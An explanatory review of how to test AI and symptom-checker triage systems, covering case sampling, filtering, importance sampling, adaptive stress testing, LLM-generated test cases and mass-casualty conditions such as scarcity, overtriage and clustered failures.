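SCARF (Symptom Checker Accuracy Reporting Framework), which Kopka and Feufel published in 2026, is a method for estimation, so it relies on cases from real patients. By contrast, eight of the 14 earlier studies of symptom checkers in the review *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* used fictitious vignettes that medical professionals had written.

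SCARF takes its sampling procedure, RepVig, from Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024), *Evaluating self-triage accuracy of laypeople, symptom-assessment apps, and large language models*. The researchers collected 8,794 posts from two weeks in June 2023 on a Reddit forum where people describe symptoms and volunteer physicians reply. They removed duplicates and posts of more than 1,000 characters, then drew from the remaining posts at random to fill quotas for 14 types of symptom, set to match what users had typed into a symptom checker. They needed 526 draws to fill 45 places. They corrected typing errors and standardized units but otherwise left the posts alone, because editing could break the links between the details patients mention and how urgent their problems are.

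The choice of cases changed which tools looked best. Drugs.com ranked first of 12 symptom checkers on the 2015 vignettes and seventh on the forum cases, while the British service NHS 111 rose from eighth to joint first. Some of this change may reflect updates to the tools, since the results on the 2015 vignettes came from an earlier study.

Even these cases are not fully representative. Kopka and colleagues rejected posts that gave too little information, as well as posts about someone else's symptoms unless the patient was an infant. Real users are often vague, and many ask on behalf of a parent or partner. People with crushing chest pain are also unlikely to post on a forum and wait for a reply.

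Only two of the 45 cases were emergencies. Five language models answered both and got five of the ten answers right. At 95% confidence, a tool that recognized both could still miss up to 78% of emergencies.

Kopka and Feufel give a minimum of 45 cases but prefer a power analysis, which would often require many more. For example, distinguishing a tool that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 90% of the time, with 80% power, takes about 200 cases per tool if each tool is tested on different cases. Few evaluators seem to choose their number of cases this way. *Assessment of a Digital Symptom Checker Tool's Accuracy* reports that evaluations have used from 3 to 400 cases.

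### A filter that removes hard cases

SCARF filters cases using two statistics, which evaluators calculate after running some tools on the whole set. Item difficulty is the share of tools that solve the case, so a higher value means an easier case. Item-total correlation measures whether the tools that solve a case also tend to do well on the others. Evaluators drop cases with a zero or negative correlation, and may drop those with a difficulty of zero.

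In *Statistical refinement of patient-centered case vignettes for digital health research*, Kopka and Feufel (2024) tried an earlier version of the filter on the 45 forum cases. For symptom checkers, six cases had negative correlations. The researchers then kept the roughly 60% of cases with the highest correlations in each symptom group. The tools' overall accuracy on this smaller set correlated at 0.995 with their accuracy on the full set. But the smaller set included only one of the two emergencies, so each tool's accuracy on emergencies could only be 0% or 100%.

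The filter did not work for language models. Nine cases had no correct answer from any of the five models, another seven had negative correlations, and only six had positive ones. The researchers could not calculate a correlation for the other 23, presumably because every model had solved them. They kept the full set. Dropping just the nine unsolved cases would have raised the models' average accuracy from 68% to 84% without any model getting better. The models rarely identified self-care cases correctly, so the filter would mostly have hidden how often they sent people to a doctor unnecessarily.

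SCARF's exception now lets evaluators keep plausible cases that physicians can solve. But it does not cover cases with a negative correlation, which can be just as important.

Suppose five tools face ten emergencies, one of which is a heart attack without chest pain. Four good tools recognize eight of the other nine emergencies but miss the heart attack. A weak tool recognizes the heart attack but only four of the others. Because the only tool that solved the heart attack case did worst on the rest, the case's correlation is negative and the filter removes it. Each good tool's score then rises from 80% to 89%. The exception does not apply, even if every physician solved the case, because one tool also solved it.

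Testers can avoid losing such a case in a safety test by dropping cases only for reasons unrelated to the tools' answers, such as an impossible set of vital signs.

Kopka and Feufel also acknowledge that current evaluations do not specifically include atypical presentations, and that it would be hard to assign them reliable reference answers. A heart attack without chest pain may therefore be missing from the test cases.

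### Enriching a test set and weighting it back

An enriched test set has a higher proportion of rare or dangerous cases than real use. Testers divide patients into groups, called strata, and decide how many cases to take from each. They can then estimate the overall error rate by weighting each group's error rate by its share of real patients.

In the following invented example, 5% of users have an emergency, but half the test cases are emergencies.

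| Group | Share of users | Cases tested | Undertriaged | Undertriage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | 5% | 300 | 15 | 5% |
| Other patients | 95% | 300 | 3 | 1% |

The system undertriaged 18 of 600 cases, or 3%, but that figure describes a population in which half the patients have an emergency. The rate for real users is

(0.05 × 5%) + (0.95 × 1%) = 1.2%.

A random sample of 600 users would contain about 30 emergencies. An enriched set with ten times as many narrows the 95% margin of error for the emergency undertriage rate from roughly 8 percentage points to 2.5. But the margin for the overall rate widens slightly, from 0.9 points to 1.1, because the set has fewer non-emergency patients, who make up 95% of users.

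The weights have to match the mix of patients where people will use the system. At a hospital where 20% of patients have an emergency, the same test results imply an undertriage rate of 1.8%. Hagiwara and colleagues saw a similar effect when they changed the mix of START tags in their generated cases. GPT-3.5 averaged 85% on sets with many green and red casualties and few black ones, and 78% on sets with equal numbers of each colour. Claude Opus 4 averaged 92% on both. If developers publish results for each group, every hospital can apply its own weights.

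Weighting each group by its share of users cannot correct for how testers chose the cases within it. In the ChatGPT Health study, the undertriage rate for emergencies dropped from 52% to 17% when the researchers added textbook cases. Choosing between the two figures would require knowing how common each kind of emergency is, not just what share of users have an emergency.

### Importance sampling

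Importance sampling applies the same idea to individual cases. Let p(x) be the probability that a real patient is of type x, and q(x) the probability that the tester draws that type. For n test cases, the estimated failure rate is

(1/n) × Σ f(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where f(xᵢ) is 1 if the system fails on case i and 0 if it does not. A type that the tester draws ten times too often gets a weight of one tenth. On average this gives the right answer, because each type appears with probability q(x) and counts for p(x)/q(x), so the q(x) cancels and leaves p(x).

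Suppose 1 in 1,000 users is having a heart attack without chest pain, and the system undertriages 20% of these users and nobody else. The true undertriage rate is then 0.02%. With random sampling, a tester would need about 125,000 cases to estimate this rate with a standard error of 20% of its value.

Now suppose the tester makes half the cases heart attacks of this kind. Each heart attack case gets a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. With 225 cases, the tester should see about 23 failures, which gives an estimate of 23 × 0.002/225, or 0.02%. The standard error is again about 20% of the true rate, but the test needs less than 1/500 as many cases.

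The reduction in cases depends on knowing p(x). If these heart attacks really affect 1 in 200 users, the true undertriage rate is 0.1%, and the estimate is five times too low. Running more cases would narrow the confidence interval but not correct this error.

Leaving out a type of patient can distort the estimate even more. Suppose the system also undertriages half of all women with a dangerous complication of late pregnancy, who make up 2 in 1,000 users. The true rate is then 0.12%. If the tester never draws such a patient, the estimate stays at 0.02%, and the tester can't detect the error from the results.

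Including such patients very rarely is not much better. If the tester drew them once in 10,000 cases, each would have a weight of 20. About 98% of tests with 225 cases would contain none and give an estimated failure rate of roughly 0.02%. A test with one such failure would give an estimate of about 9%. The estimates would be correct on average over many tests, but almost every individual estimate would be badly wrong.

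A common safeguard is to draw part of the test set at random from real patients. If a fifth of the cases are drawn this way, no case can have a weight above five. The random draw may also include a type of case that the tester never thought of.

Hospital records can supply rough estimates of how often each kind of case occurs in emergency departments, but no comparable source exists for mass-casualty incidents. Testers can still draw extra mass-casualty cases of any kind, but without such estimates they cannot convert the results into a trustworthy failure rate.

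### Adaptive stress testing

Importance sampling requires some idea of where the failures are. Adaptive stress testing looks for them. Aviation researchers developed the method in the 2010s to test ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision, and others later applied it to self-driving cars. It has four parts:

- The simulator runs the system through a situation that unfolds in steps.
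- A search procedure changes the conditions at each step, such as sensor noise or the behaviour of another aircraft.
- The failure criterion is a rule that a computer can check, such as two aircraft passing within a set distance.
- The likelihood states how probable each change is.

The likelihood keeps the search realistic. Without it, the search might report that the system fails when every sensor breaks at once, which engineers already know. The method instead looks for the most probable sequence of changes that ends in a failure. It does this by maximizing

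log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(x_T),

where x₁ to x_T are the changes at each step and each probability takes account of what has already happened. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities.

In a triage version, the simulator might present a patient waiting in an emergency department while software reassesses her every few minutes. The software could be counted as failing if she meets the definition of an emergency for 15 minutes and it does not raise her priority. At each step, the search can change her condition, her answers or the data that reach the software.

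Suppose the search finds two ways to make the software fail. In the first, the patient answers a question vaguely (probability 0.3), her breathing rate rises from 28 to 32 (0.1) and a sensor drops out for one reading (0.05), which gives the sequence a probability of 0.0015. In the second, four sensors drop out at once, which has a probability of 0.05⁴, or about 0.000006, if they fail independently. The search reports the first sequence because it is 240 times more probable.

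The procedure begins with more or less random changes. A run that ends without a failure gets a penalty, which is smaller if the run came close to failing. The search then tries more changes like those in the best runs, and after thousands of runs it concentrates on the most plausible sequences of changes that cause failures. Some versions use the kind of tree search that game-playing programs use to choose moves, and others use reinforcement learning, which uses the scores to learn which changes to make.

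The system's failure rate is the total probability of every sequence that leads to a failure. The search finds only some of these sequences, so the probability of a single one, here 0.0015, can't be taken as the failure rate. A search that finds no failures is also weak evidence of safety, because it may have settled on a kind of change that doesn't expose them.

Nobody appears to have published a test of this kind for a triage system. It would need simulated patients whose condition changes over time, and Wunderlich's artificial trauma patients, who deteriorate while they wait, would be a starting point. It would also need a model of how that condition appears to the software as speech, text or sensor readings.

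Defining a failure is difficult. The search runs too many cases for physicians to judge, so testers would need a rule such as START. The search would then also report as failures the cases in which the software was right and START was wrong.

Estimating how likely a case is will probably be the biggest obstacle for systems that read or hear language. Records can show how often breathing rates rise or sensors fail, but not how often a patient says "I'm probably fine" instead of "I can't breathe". A language model can assign a probability to either sentence, but that probability reflects how typical the words are of its training text rather than how often frightened patients use them.

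### A search without a likelihood

The closest method to such a search for medical language models is MedMistake, which Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues (2025) describe in *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations*. One language model played a patient and another played a doctor, and two other models judged their conversations. A model then extracted 7,010 mistakes from the doctors' worst-rated answers and turned each into a short patient question that might provoke the same error.

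The researchers put each question to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and kept it if either model repeated the mistake. If both answered correctly, the researchers could use another prompt to produce a harder version and test that. This yielded 3,390 questions. Patient safety and triage mistakes were among the easiest to reproduce, at 1,275 of 1,721 (74%).

MedMistake therefore has a failure criterion and a simple search, but no estimate of how likely patients are to ask each question. It favours questions that cause errors, even if patients would never ask them. Medical experts partly compensated for this by checking 299 of the questions and the mistakes behind them. They confirmed 215 (72%), including four duplicates. If the unchecked questions are of similar quality, more than 800 of them are invalid.

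GPT-5.2, the best of 12 models, got 53% of the confirmed questions right, and Mistral Large, the worst, got 13%. These scores don't measure how often the models fail in general, because the set includes only questions that a model had already failed. The selection also distorts the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 20%, and Proniakin and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because its own failures were used to select the questions.

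Only nine MedMistake questions fall under urgency and triage, though some of the heart and neurological questions also depend on urgency. Many others test whether a reply includes a particular step, such as a formal suicide risk assessment. The same language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged the conversations, wrote the questions and decided whether the first two models had repeated the mistakes, so an error in its medical knowledge could affect all three steps. MedMistake is useful as a list of suspected weaknesses for clinicians to investigate.

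### Cases written by language models

Language models can now write test cases almost for free. Whether they produce new kinds of cases or just reword what the test designers already knew depends mainly on the prompt and on which cases the checks reject.

A large set of simulated cases can still be narrow. Hagiwara and colleagues built a generator, Syn-STARTS, that produced 2,000 casualties, 500 for each START colour. It used a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, which was given the START rules and some examples and could record only walking, breathing, circulation and response to commands. START has just eight routes to a tag, five of which lead to red, so the 2,000 casualties are variations in age, sex, injury and setting on those eight routes.

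The generated cases also have a narrow vocabulary. Sets of 54 generated cases used 187 different words on average, while the 54 human-written cases used 310 in descriptions of about the same length. This is partly because the automated checks reject any description that does not match the recorded measurements. Hagiwara and colleagues acknowledge that allowing more varied language could make those checks less reliable.

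One check also rejects any casualty who can walk but has no pulse at the wrist. That combination is usually an error, but it can occur in someone with a badly injured arm, whom START would tag green. A check that removes unlikely combinations can therefore remove patients whom the protocol itself gets wrong.

*TriageSim* (Srirag, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used de-identified emergency department records and cases from one American and one Australian triage manual to generate 814 conversations between two language models, one playing a nurse and the other a patient. A third model kept the facts of each case consistent and supplied vital signs when the nurse asked for them. The researchers varied the patients' fluency, memory and tendency to wander off the subject, and turned the text into 26 hours of speech in four accents. The conversations cost about $1,000 to generate.

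A clinician read 50 of the transcripts to look for warning signs. The simulated nurse had noted 96% of the signs that the clinician found, and 94% of those it noted were correct. This shows that the conversations make medical sense, but not that real patients talk like this.

Three language models that read the conversations agreed only modestly with the reference answers, with weighted kappas between 0.21 and 0.39. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of clinical reasoning, since the models did nearly as well on automatic transcripts of the audio as on the original text. Another explanation is that some conversations lack the necessary evidence. The reference answers came from the original cases, but a vital sign appears in the conversation only if the simulated nurse asked for it. If she never asked for the patient's blood pressure, a dangerously low reading would be missing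 from the transcript.

A generator can also write whole incidents. For *Can a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model Be Used to Create Mass Casualty Incident Simulation Scenarios?* (2025), Navarro, Atkinson and colleagues gave data from US injury databases to a version of GPT-4 and had it write ten training scenarios with a total of 62 patients. Two raters with trauma training scored each scenario out of 100 for qualities such as clear learning objectives and a believable clinical course. The median score was 78.5, compared with 94 for two published scenarios written by people. After the raters suggested changes, the median for the generated scenarios also reached 94. Each scenario cost about four cents to generate and took a rater about 25 minutes to review.

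These scores are weak evidence of whether the scenarios would test a triage system well. Navarro and colleagues note that the scale does not measure triage accuracy or resource use, and that there is no widely accepted checklist for mass-casualty scenarios. The scores were also likely to improve because the raters' own comments guided the revision. Agreement between raters on the two published scenarios is unclear, because it is 1.00 in the article's abstract and 0.667 in its results.

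| Generated set | Size | Source of the clinical content | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syn-STARTS | 2,000 casualties | START rules and examples | three physicians compared 20 pairs |
| TriageSim | 814 conversations | hospital records and two manuals | one clinician read 50 |
| Trauma scenarios | 10 incidents, 62 patients | US injury databases | two raters scored all ten |
| MedMistake | 3,390 questions | simulated consultations | experts reviewed 299 |

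TriageSim probably adds the most variety, because real records contain conditions that no designer listed. Its generator varies how patients present these conditions, but the conditions themselves still come from the records and manuals. The trauma scenarios are less varied, because the researchers told the model to concentrate on the most frequent kinds of US incident. Syn-STARTS gives a more precise estimate of how well a model follows START, but hardly widens the range of patients.

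Language models are trained on far more medical text than any panel of experts has read, so they might suggest rare conditions that the panel would forget. But the triage systems under test are often language models trained on similar text. If that text describes a condition poorly, the model generating the cases is likely to leave it out and the triage system is likely to handle it badly, so the test could miss the failure.

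None of the four studies measured how many new kinds of case its generator produced. Testers could ask clinicians to list the kinds of patient they would include before seeing any generated cases, then count the medically sound generated cases that fall outside the list. They could also apply the missing-mass check to the generator by measuring what share of a random sample of real patients belongs to types missing from the generated set. A more direct measure would be the number of failure modes that the generated cases reveal and the experts' own cases do not.

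### From a failure to a rate

A failure mode found by a search can contribute to an estimate, but testers have to measure its frequency separately. Suppose a search shows that a system undertriages older patients who take blood thinners and play down a fall. Testers would first define the pattern and look for it in a random sample of patient records. If 6 of 2,000 patients fit the definition, the pattern occurs in about 0.3% of patients.

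The search kept the original cases because the system failed on them, so the testers would then need new cases that fit the definition to estimate how often it fails. If the system undertriages 40 of 100 new cases, this failure mode leads to undertriage for about 0.12% of all patients (0.3% × 40%). With only six matching records, the true figure could plausibly be between 0.04% and 0.26%, even if the 40% were exact. Reading more records would narrow that range more than writing more cases.

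## What mass-casualty conditions add that single-patient tests leave out

In a single-patient test, the answer to one case never affects another patient. In a mass-casualty incident, casualties compete for the same ambulances and staff, so a wrong tag can deprive someone else of a place in an ambulance. Casualties also often share the same cause of injury, so a single fault can produce many wrong tags at once. A test set can have enough independent cases, sound reference answers and good coverage of patient types and still not test for either problem.

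### Scarce resources make priority relative

Suppose an explosion injures 60 people, 10 of them critically, and the first ambulances have room for four. Two triage systems flag casualties for immediate transport.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Critical casualties flagged | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Other casualties flagged | 3 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Total flagged | 12 | 40 |
| Share of flagged casualties who are critical | 75% | 25% |
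| Critical casualties among four taken at random | 3 on average | 1 on average |

If the crews take four flagged casualties at random, they move an average of 4 × 9/12 = 3 critical patients with system A and 4 × 10/40 = 1 with system B. With B, there is also a 30% chance that none of the four is critical. That can't happen with A, because only three of the people it flags could have waited.

Yet B has the better record on undertriage. It would recognize every critical patient in a test of one patient at a time, while A would miss one in ten. The same test would show that B flags 60% of non-critical patients, compared with 6% for A. It would not show how the extra flags affect the care of other patients, because single-patient cases don't include the number of ambulances or who else is waiting. Testing 6,000 patients instead of 60 would measure these rates more precisely but still would not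 show that effect.

Which system does better depends on how many casualties can leave at once. If 40 could leave, crews following B's flags would move all 10 critical patients. Crews using A would take the 12 flagged casualties and 28 of the others, and those 40 casualties in all would include 9.6 critical patients on average. In this example, crews move more critical patients with A than with B unless at least 39 of the 60 casualties can leave at once.

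Real crews would probably re-examine the flagged casualties instead of choosing among them at random. Frykberg (2002), in *Medical Management of Disasters and Mass Casualties From Terrorist Bombings*, recommends a second triage site to screen casualties further. That would help B, but it takes staff and time when both are short.

Scarcity can also change the reference answer for the same patient, which a written case with one fixed answer can't represent. Someone with extensive burns might get a red tag when ten people are hurt. When a hundred are hurt, that person might instead get SALT's grey tag, which is for people whom the available resources probably cannot save.

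A system can allow for scarcity only if its threshold for flagging can move. Suppose a missed emergency is R times as costly as an unnecessary referral, and a patient has probability p of being an emergency. Referral has the lower expected cost when pR is greater than 1 − p, which means when

p > 1/(1 + R).

With R = 5 the threshold is about 17%, and with R = 1 it is 50%. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) estimated each model's implied R by comparing its stated probabilities with its triage advice on the Mount Sinai vignettes. The implied ratio varied widely between models when the prompt did not specify one. Telling GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral raised the share of emergencies it recognized by roughly 50%, without increasing unnecessary referrals. That result comes from the same two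 emergency conditions as the original study. The Claude models shifted less than the prompt specified, and some small models without reasoning hardly shifted at all.

No fixed R works at a scene with four places. To move as many critical patients as possible, it is best to rank all the casualties by their probability of being critical and take the top four. The threshold is then the fourth-highest probability, which nobody knows until every casualty has been assessed. Yamin and colleagues tested one patient at a time, so it is unknown whether a language model would adjust sensibly when told how many ambulances there are.

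### Overtriage and deaths after bombings

Frykberg's review of published results from ten bombings or groups of bombings is the best-known evidence that overtriage kills. He measured overtriage as the share of casualties assigned to immediate care who were not critically injured. By that measure, overtriage would be 25% for system A and 75% for system B. Critical mortality is the share of critically injured survivors who later died.

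| Bombing | Critically injured survivors | Overtriage | Later deaths among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guildford, 1974 | 22 | 8% | 0 |
| Craigavon, 1970s | 113 | 20% | 5 (4%) |
| Oklahoma City, 1995 | 52 | 37% | 5 (10%) |
| Tower of London, 1974 | 10 | 47% | 1 (10%) |
| Buenos Aires, 1994 | 14 | 56% | 4 (29%) |
| Birmingham, 1974 | 9 | 57% | 2 (22%) |
| Bologna, 1980 | 48 | 73% | 11 (23%) |
| Cu Chi, Vietnam, 1969 | 3 | 75% | 1 (33%) |
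| Old Bailey, London, 1973 | 4 | 79% | 1 (25%) |
| Beirut, 1983 | 19 | 80% | 7 (37%) |

The correlation between overtriage and critical mortality is 0.92. Frykberg attributes this to large numbers of less serious cases delaying the discovery and treatment of the few critical ones. The mechanism is the same as in the ambulance example, with hospital staff in place of vehicles.

The counts are so small that one more death at Cu Chi would have doubled its mortality to 67%, and four of the ten rows have ten or fewer critically injured survivors. Beirut and Cu Chi were also isolated. Frykberg points out that rescuers there had to evacuate everyone over long distances, which both raised overtriage and delayed treatment. Six of the seven late deaths in Beirut were among people who waited more than six hours for rescue and treatment. But leaving out both places only lowers the correlation to 0.90,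 so isolation cannot be the whole explanation.

Differences in who counts as critical could also produce the pattern. Suppose a hospital gives immediate care to 40 casualties and classifies 20 of them as critical, and four of those 20 die. Its overtriage is 50% and its critical mortality is 20%. If it had classified only the worst 10 as critical, including the four who died, overtriage would be 75% and critical mortality 40%, with the same triage and care.

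Frykberg and Tepas (1988) found almost the same correlation in an earlier analysis, *Terrorist bombings. Lessons learned from Belfast to Beirut*. They reviewed 220 incidents and reported an r² of 0.845 across the major ones, or a correlation of 0.92. Eight of the ten rows in the 2002 table are bombings from before 1988, so the two results are not independent.

*Is Overtriage Associated With Increased Mortality?* (2007) used a computer model in which critical and non-critical patients moved through a limited number of trauma bays and operating rooms. Overtriage raised deaths in some scenarios and lowered them in others, depending on its cause. For example, overtriage can rise because triage officers classify more patients as critical and so catch more of those who are, or because there are fewer critical patients. The number of critical patients per staffed treatment unit mattered more than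 overtriage in every scenario. Frykberg himself cites a simulation by Hirshberg and colleagues in which cutting overtriage from 50% to 25% did not improve outcomes.

Overtriage probably causes deaths when it fills the places that critical patients need. But testers can't use the bombing data to convert a triage system's overtriage rate into a number of deaths. To estimate that, they would need to simulate the ambulances, beds and staff at a particular kind of incident.

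### Patients who get worse while they wait

A casualty who needs a yellow tag at first may need a red tag half an hour later. A written case describes the patient at one moment, so it can't test whether a system reassesses the patient or changes its answer when their condition changes.

In *Performance of Sieve versus SwissPre Prehospital Triage Algorithms*, Stuby, Fehlmann and colleagues (2025) used simulated casualties who deteriorate. A model of the heart, lungs and brain calculated how each fire victim would fare without treatment. At a Swiss congress, 67 participants, mostly paramedics, triaged the same 30 casualties. Half used Sieve, a short set of rules much like START, and the rest used SwissPre, a longer method designed with fires in mind. A red tag was correct if the model predicted death within 60 minutes.

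Sieve users got 17.1 of the 30 right on average and SwissPre users got 15.5, a difference of 1.6 (95% interval 0.4 to 2.8). When the researchers moved the cut-off to 120 minutes, the advantage disappeared. The right tag, and even which method is better, can therefore depend on how long help will take, which a description of the patient does not include. The participants needed about 45 minutes for the 30 casualties, so a lone responder working at that pace would reach the last one with about 15 minutes of the hour left.

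Although the trial was set in a fire, none of its 30 casualties had stridor, the noisy breathing of a narrowed airway. Stridor calls for a red tag under SwissPre but is not part of Sieve. Because the trial's 2,010 triage decisions covered only those 30 casualties, they provide much more evidence about how different people use the methods than about how the methods work on other patients.

No AI system took part. The nearest evidence on AI comes from the six language models, which did worse when they triaged simulated conversations in stages than when they triaged completed records. Those simulated patients revealed more over time but did not deteriorate, so the claim that an AI system would leave an outdated tag in place is an inference.

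### Missing and corrupted inputs

At a disaster scene, some casualties can't speak, nobody has their medical history and sensors may fail. A system can then mistakenly treat a missing sign as a normal one. For example, if nobody has recorded a breathing rate, a system that assumes it is normal could give a yellow tag to someone taking 32 breaths a minute.

Researchers have observed this kind of failure in language models, though not at disaster scenes. In a preprint, *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts*, Auger and Scott (2026) simulated patients with 33 kinds of headache and facial pain. A scripted doctor asked about up to 40 clinical features, and a language model answered as the patient. The researchers varied the number of features covered from eight to all 40 and gave the transcripts to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini.

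When given full histories, GPT-5.2 listed the correct diagnosis among its possibilities 97.5% of the time. The models also had to choose a level of care, and Auger and Scott counted a routine appointment or self-care as unsafe for conditions that threatened life or sight.

| | Full history | 20% of the history |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe triage of emergencies, GPT-5.2 | 7.0% | 42.9% |
| Unsafe triage of emergencies, GPT-5-mini | 9.3% | 54.8% |
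| Declined to decide on a scan or other test, GPT-5.2 | 5.2% | 13.8% |
| Declined to decide on a scan or other test, GPT-5-mini | 3.5% | 7.2% |

The percentages for GPT-5.2's unsafe advice match 3 of 43 emergencies and 18 of 42. These numbers are small, but chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. Both models rarely declined to decide, even with 80% of the information missing. Given 40% of the history or less, both advised against a spinal fluid test for every patient with bleeding around the brain who would normally get one.

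The result is partly due to the design, because the triage question offered four levels of care and no way to ask for more information. Auger and Scott argue that doctors become more cautious when information is missing, but they report no results from doctors on the same transcripts. Doctors might also misjudge a patient whose remaining answers contain no warning sign. Even so, a system meant for disaster scenes should pass this kind of test, and single-patient cases are enough to run it. Testers can delete each input in turn and check whether the system asks for it or moves to a more urgent tag.

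Giving a model less information doesn't always lower its score. *LLM-Assisted Emergency Triage Benchmark* (Sebastian, Tobden and Solaiman, 2025) used emergency department records to predict which patients would soon need intensive care or die in hospital. Language models helped prepare the data, but conventional statistical models made the predictions. The hospital version of the data included laboratory results, which were left out of a field version meant to resemble a mass-casualty scene. Each model's score was how often it ranked a patient who deteriorated above one who did not, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best model scored 0.73 on the hospital version and 0.79 on the field version.

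Sebastian and colleagues suspect that noisy laboratory data in their small sample caused this. The sample had 222 visits by only 64 patients, about 19 of whom were in the test set, so chance could also explain it. The field version also kept the urgency level assigned by emergency department triage, which would not be available at a disaster scene. The comparison therefore provides almost no evidence of how a system would perform in the field.

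Neither study deliberately corrupted an input. A sensor that reports 22 breaths a minute for a casualty who is taking 32 may be more dangerous than one that reports nothing, because the false value looks normal. If Sebastian and colleagues are right about the laboratory data, their models did better with fewer inputs than with unreliable ones.

### A changed mix of injuries

Bombs and building collapses injure people differently from the falls and road crashes common in trauma records. *Prehospital Trauma Care in Disasters and Other Mass Casualty Incidents* reports severe injuries in close to 29% of terrorist blast victims, compared with 10% of other trauma patients.

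A higher share of critical casualties makes a red tag more likely to be correct, even if the system's error rates stay the same. Suppose system A flags 90% of critical patients and 6% of the rest. If 10% of casualties are critical, 63% of those it flags will be critical. If 29% are, the figure rises to 86%. But there are also more critical casualties than ambulances, so the system has to choose among red-tagged patients, which START offers no way to do.

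Error rates may also change, because blast injuries differ from ordinary injuries. A shock wave can damage the lungs and ears without leaving an obvious wound. The mix of injuries also varies between bombings. Frykberg cites attacks in Jerusalem that killed 7.8% of 204 casualties in the open air and 49% of 93 casualties inside buses, where walls reflect the blast.

A very large sample of ordinary patients doesn't make up for missing mass-casualty conditions. One study in the systematic review *Management of mass casualty incidents* applied START to the records of 530,695 trauma patients. Random error is negligible in a sample that large, but the reviewers marked the study as having no mass-casualty setting.

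### One unusual cause, many casualties

A rare type of patient can become the most common type at a single event. Suppose a leaking gas damages the lungs over several hours, and most of the victims can still walk at first. A system that has learned START's rule for patients who can walk would tag them green. If such patients make up 1 in 5,000 ordinary emergencies, a random test set of 300 cases has a 94% chance of containing none. The fault would affect very few people in daily use, but it could affect nearly everyone injured in a leak with 60 victims.

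Errors clustered in this way during a hospital exercise in Heidelberg that simulated a boiler explosion. *Improving preparedness for mass casualty incidents in hospitals* (von der Forst, Schaefer and colleagues, 2026) reports how physicians using a written algorithm triaged 69 of the 91 simulated casualties. The physicians tagged seven casualties green who should have been tagged yellow. Six of the seven had the same main symptoms, deafness and bleeding from the ear after the blast. The eight red cases that the physicians tagged yellow had no particular feature in common.

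These were human errors, but software could make such clusters worse. Responders differ in training and judgement, so one may notice what another missed. If they all carry the same model, every device is prone to the same errors. ChatGPT Health gave 32 responses about one asthma patient and undertriaged the patient in 28 of them. Thunderstorms in the pollen season sometimes set off asthma attacks in many people at once. If 60 of them resembled that patient, the same failure rate would mean about 52 wrong answers in one evening.

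For this kind of failure, each event counts as one observation. Suppose a system handles 20 simulated events of 60 casualties each without an error. If the 1,200 casualties were independent, the upper bound on its error rate would be about 0.25%. But if a shared cause decides whether the system fails for everyone in an event, the effective sample size is 20, however many casualties each event includes. The upper bound on the share of events that would trigger a mass failure is then 14%. Lowering it to 1% would take about 300 error-free events, drawn at random from the kinds of event the system might face.

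No list of past disasters is long or complete enough to provide a sample for estimating a triage AI's failure rate. Testers can still simulate at least one event for each known cause of casualties, such as different gases, burns, blasts and crushing. This would not give that rate, but it could reveal a type of event the AI handles badly before a real one happens.

### Overloaded staff and failed communications

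A correct tag is useless if it doesn't reach the people who load the ambulances. Most tests of triage software check only the output, not whether one person entered the right data and another acted on the answer.

Frykberg describes a Dallas hospital that dealt with three aircraft crashes in three years. Incoming calls overwhelmed its telephone lines, and communication with the crash scene was one of its main problems. The hospital later gave its command post protected lines and used walkie-talkies. A triage system that depends on a mobile network or a remote server could fail for the same reason, and all its users would lose it at once.

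Equipment and staffing problems limited ultrasound triage at a trauma centre in New Delhi, where injuries during the Holi festival create a surge of patients. In *Evaluation of Nurse-Led Sono-Triage* (Sinha, Bhoi and colleagues, 2026), trained nurses used ultrasound to look for internal injuries in patients with yellow tags. Across four festivals, they scanned 438 patients and found that eight (1.8%) needed a red tag. Another 273 patients with yellow tags were not scanned because the machine's battery had run out or no trained nurse was available during a handover.

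If internal injuries were equally common in those 273 patients, about five more had one that the scans would have found. Radiologists agreed with the nurses on every scan, but only 62% of the patients who should have been scanned were. An accuracy figure based on completed scans leaves out the patients who were missed. An accuracy figure for triage software has the same gap if testers count only cases where the device was working and someone had time to use it.

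Staff also have little time to enter data. In the Heidelberg exercise, physicians took an average of 159 seconds per casualty. At that speed, a single team would need more than two and a half hours for 60 casualties. A system that requires a long description of each patient may therefore get a hurried or incomplete one. Testers could measure this by having staff enter cases under time pressure and with interruptions.

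### Testing a whole event

An event scenario can include scarcity, delay and competition between patients, and testers can score it by the outcomes of all the patients. *Using AI to Optimize Patient Transfer and Resource Utilization During Mass-Casualty Incidents* (Liu, Souza and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of this kind called MasTER, a command dashboard for incidents in the Toronto area with an AI agent that suggests which hospital should take each patient. The agent weighs the patient's condition and needs against hospital capacity and travel. It learned by trial and error in 10,000 simulated incidents with 10 to 500 patients each.

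Six trauma surgeons and 24 medical trainees each managed an incident with 20 patients and another with 60. They did each one twice, with and without the agent's suggestions. The results for 60 patients were:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated deaths, surgeons | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| Simulated deaths, trainees | 6.9% | 2.9% |
| Needed resources available at the chosen hospital, all participants | 81% | 93% |
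| Time to assign all patients, all participants | 133 minutes | 73 minutes |

The agent did even better when it worked alone. In the 20-patient incident, deaths were too rare for a useful comparison, with about seven across all 30 runs without AI and one across the runs with AI.

The death rate in MasTER includes the effect of each triage decision on later patients, which single-patient tests can't measure. Sending a patient to the wrong hospital can harm that patient and also uses a bed that a later patient may need. Systems A and B would have very different results in such a simulation, because B would fill the ambulances with people who could wait.

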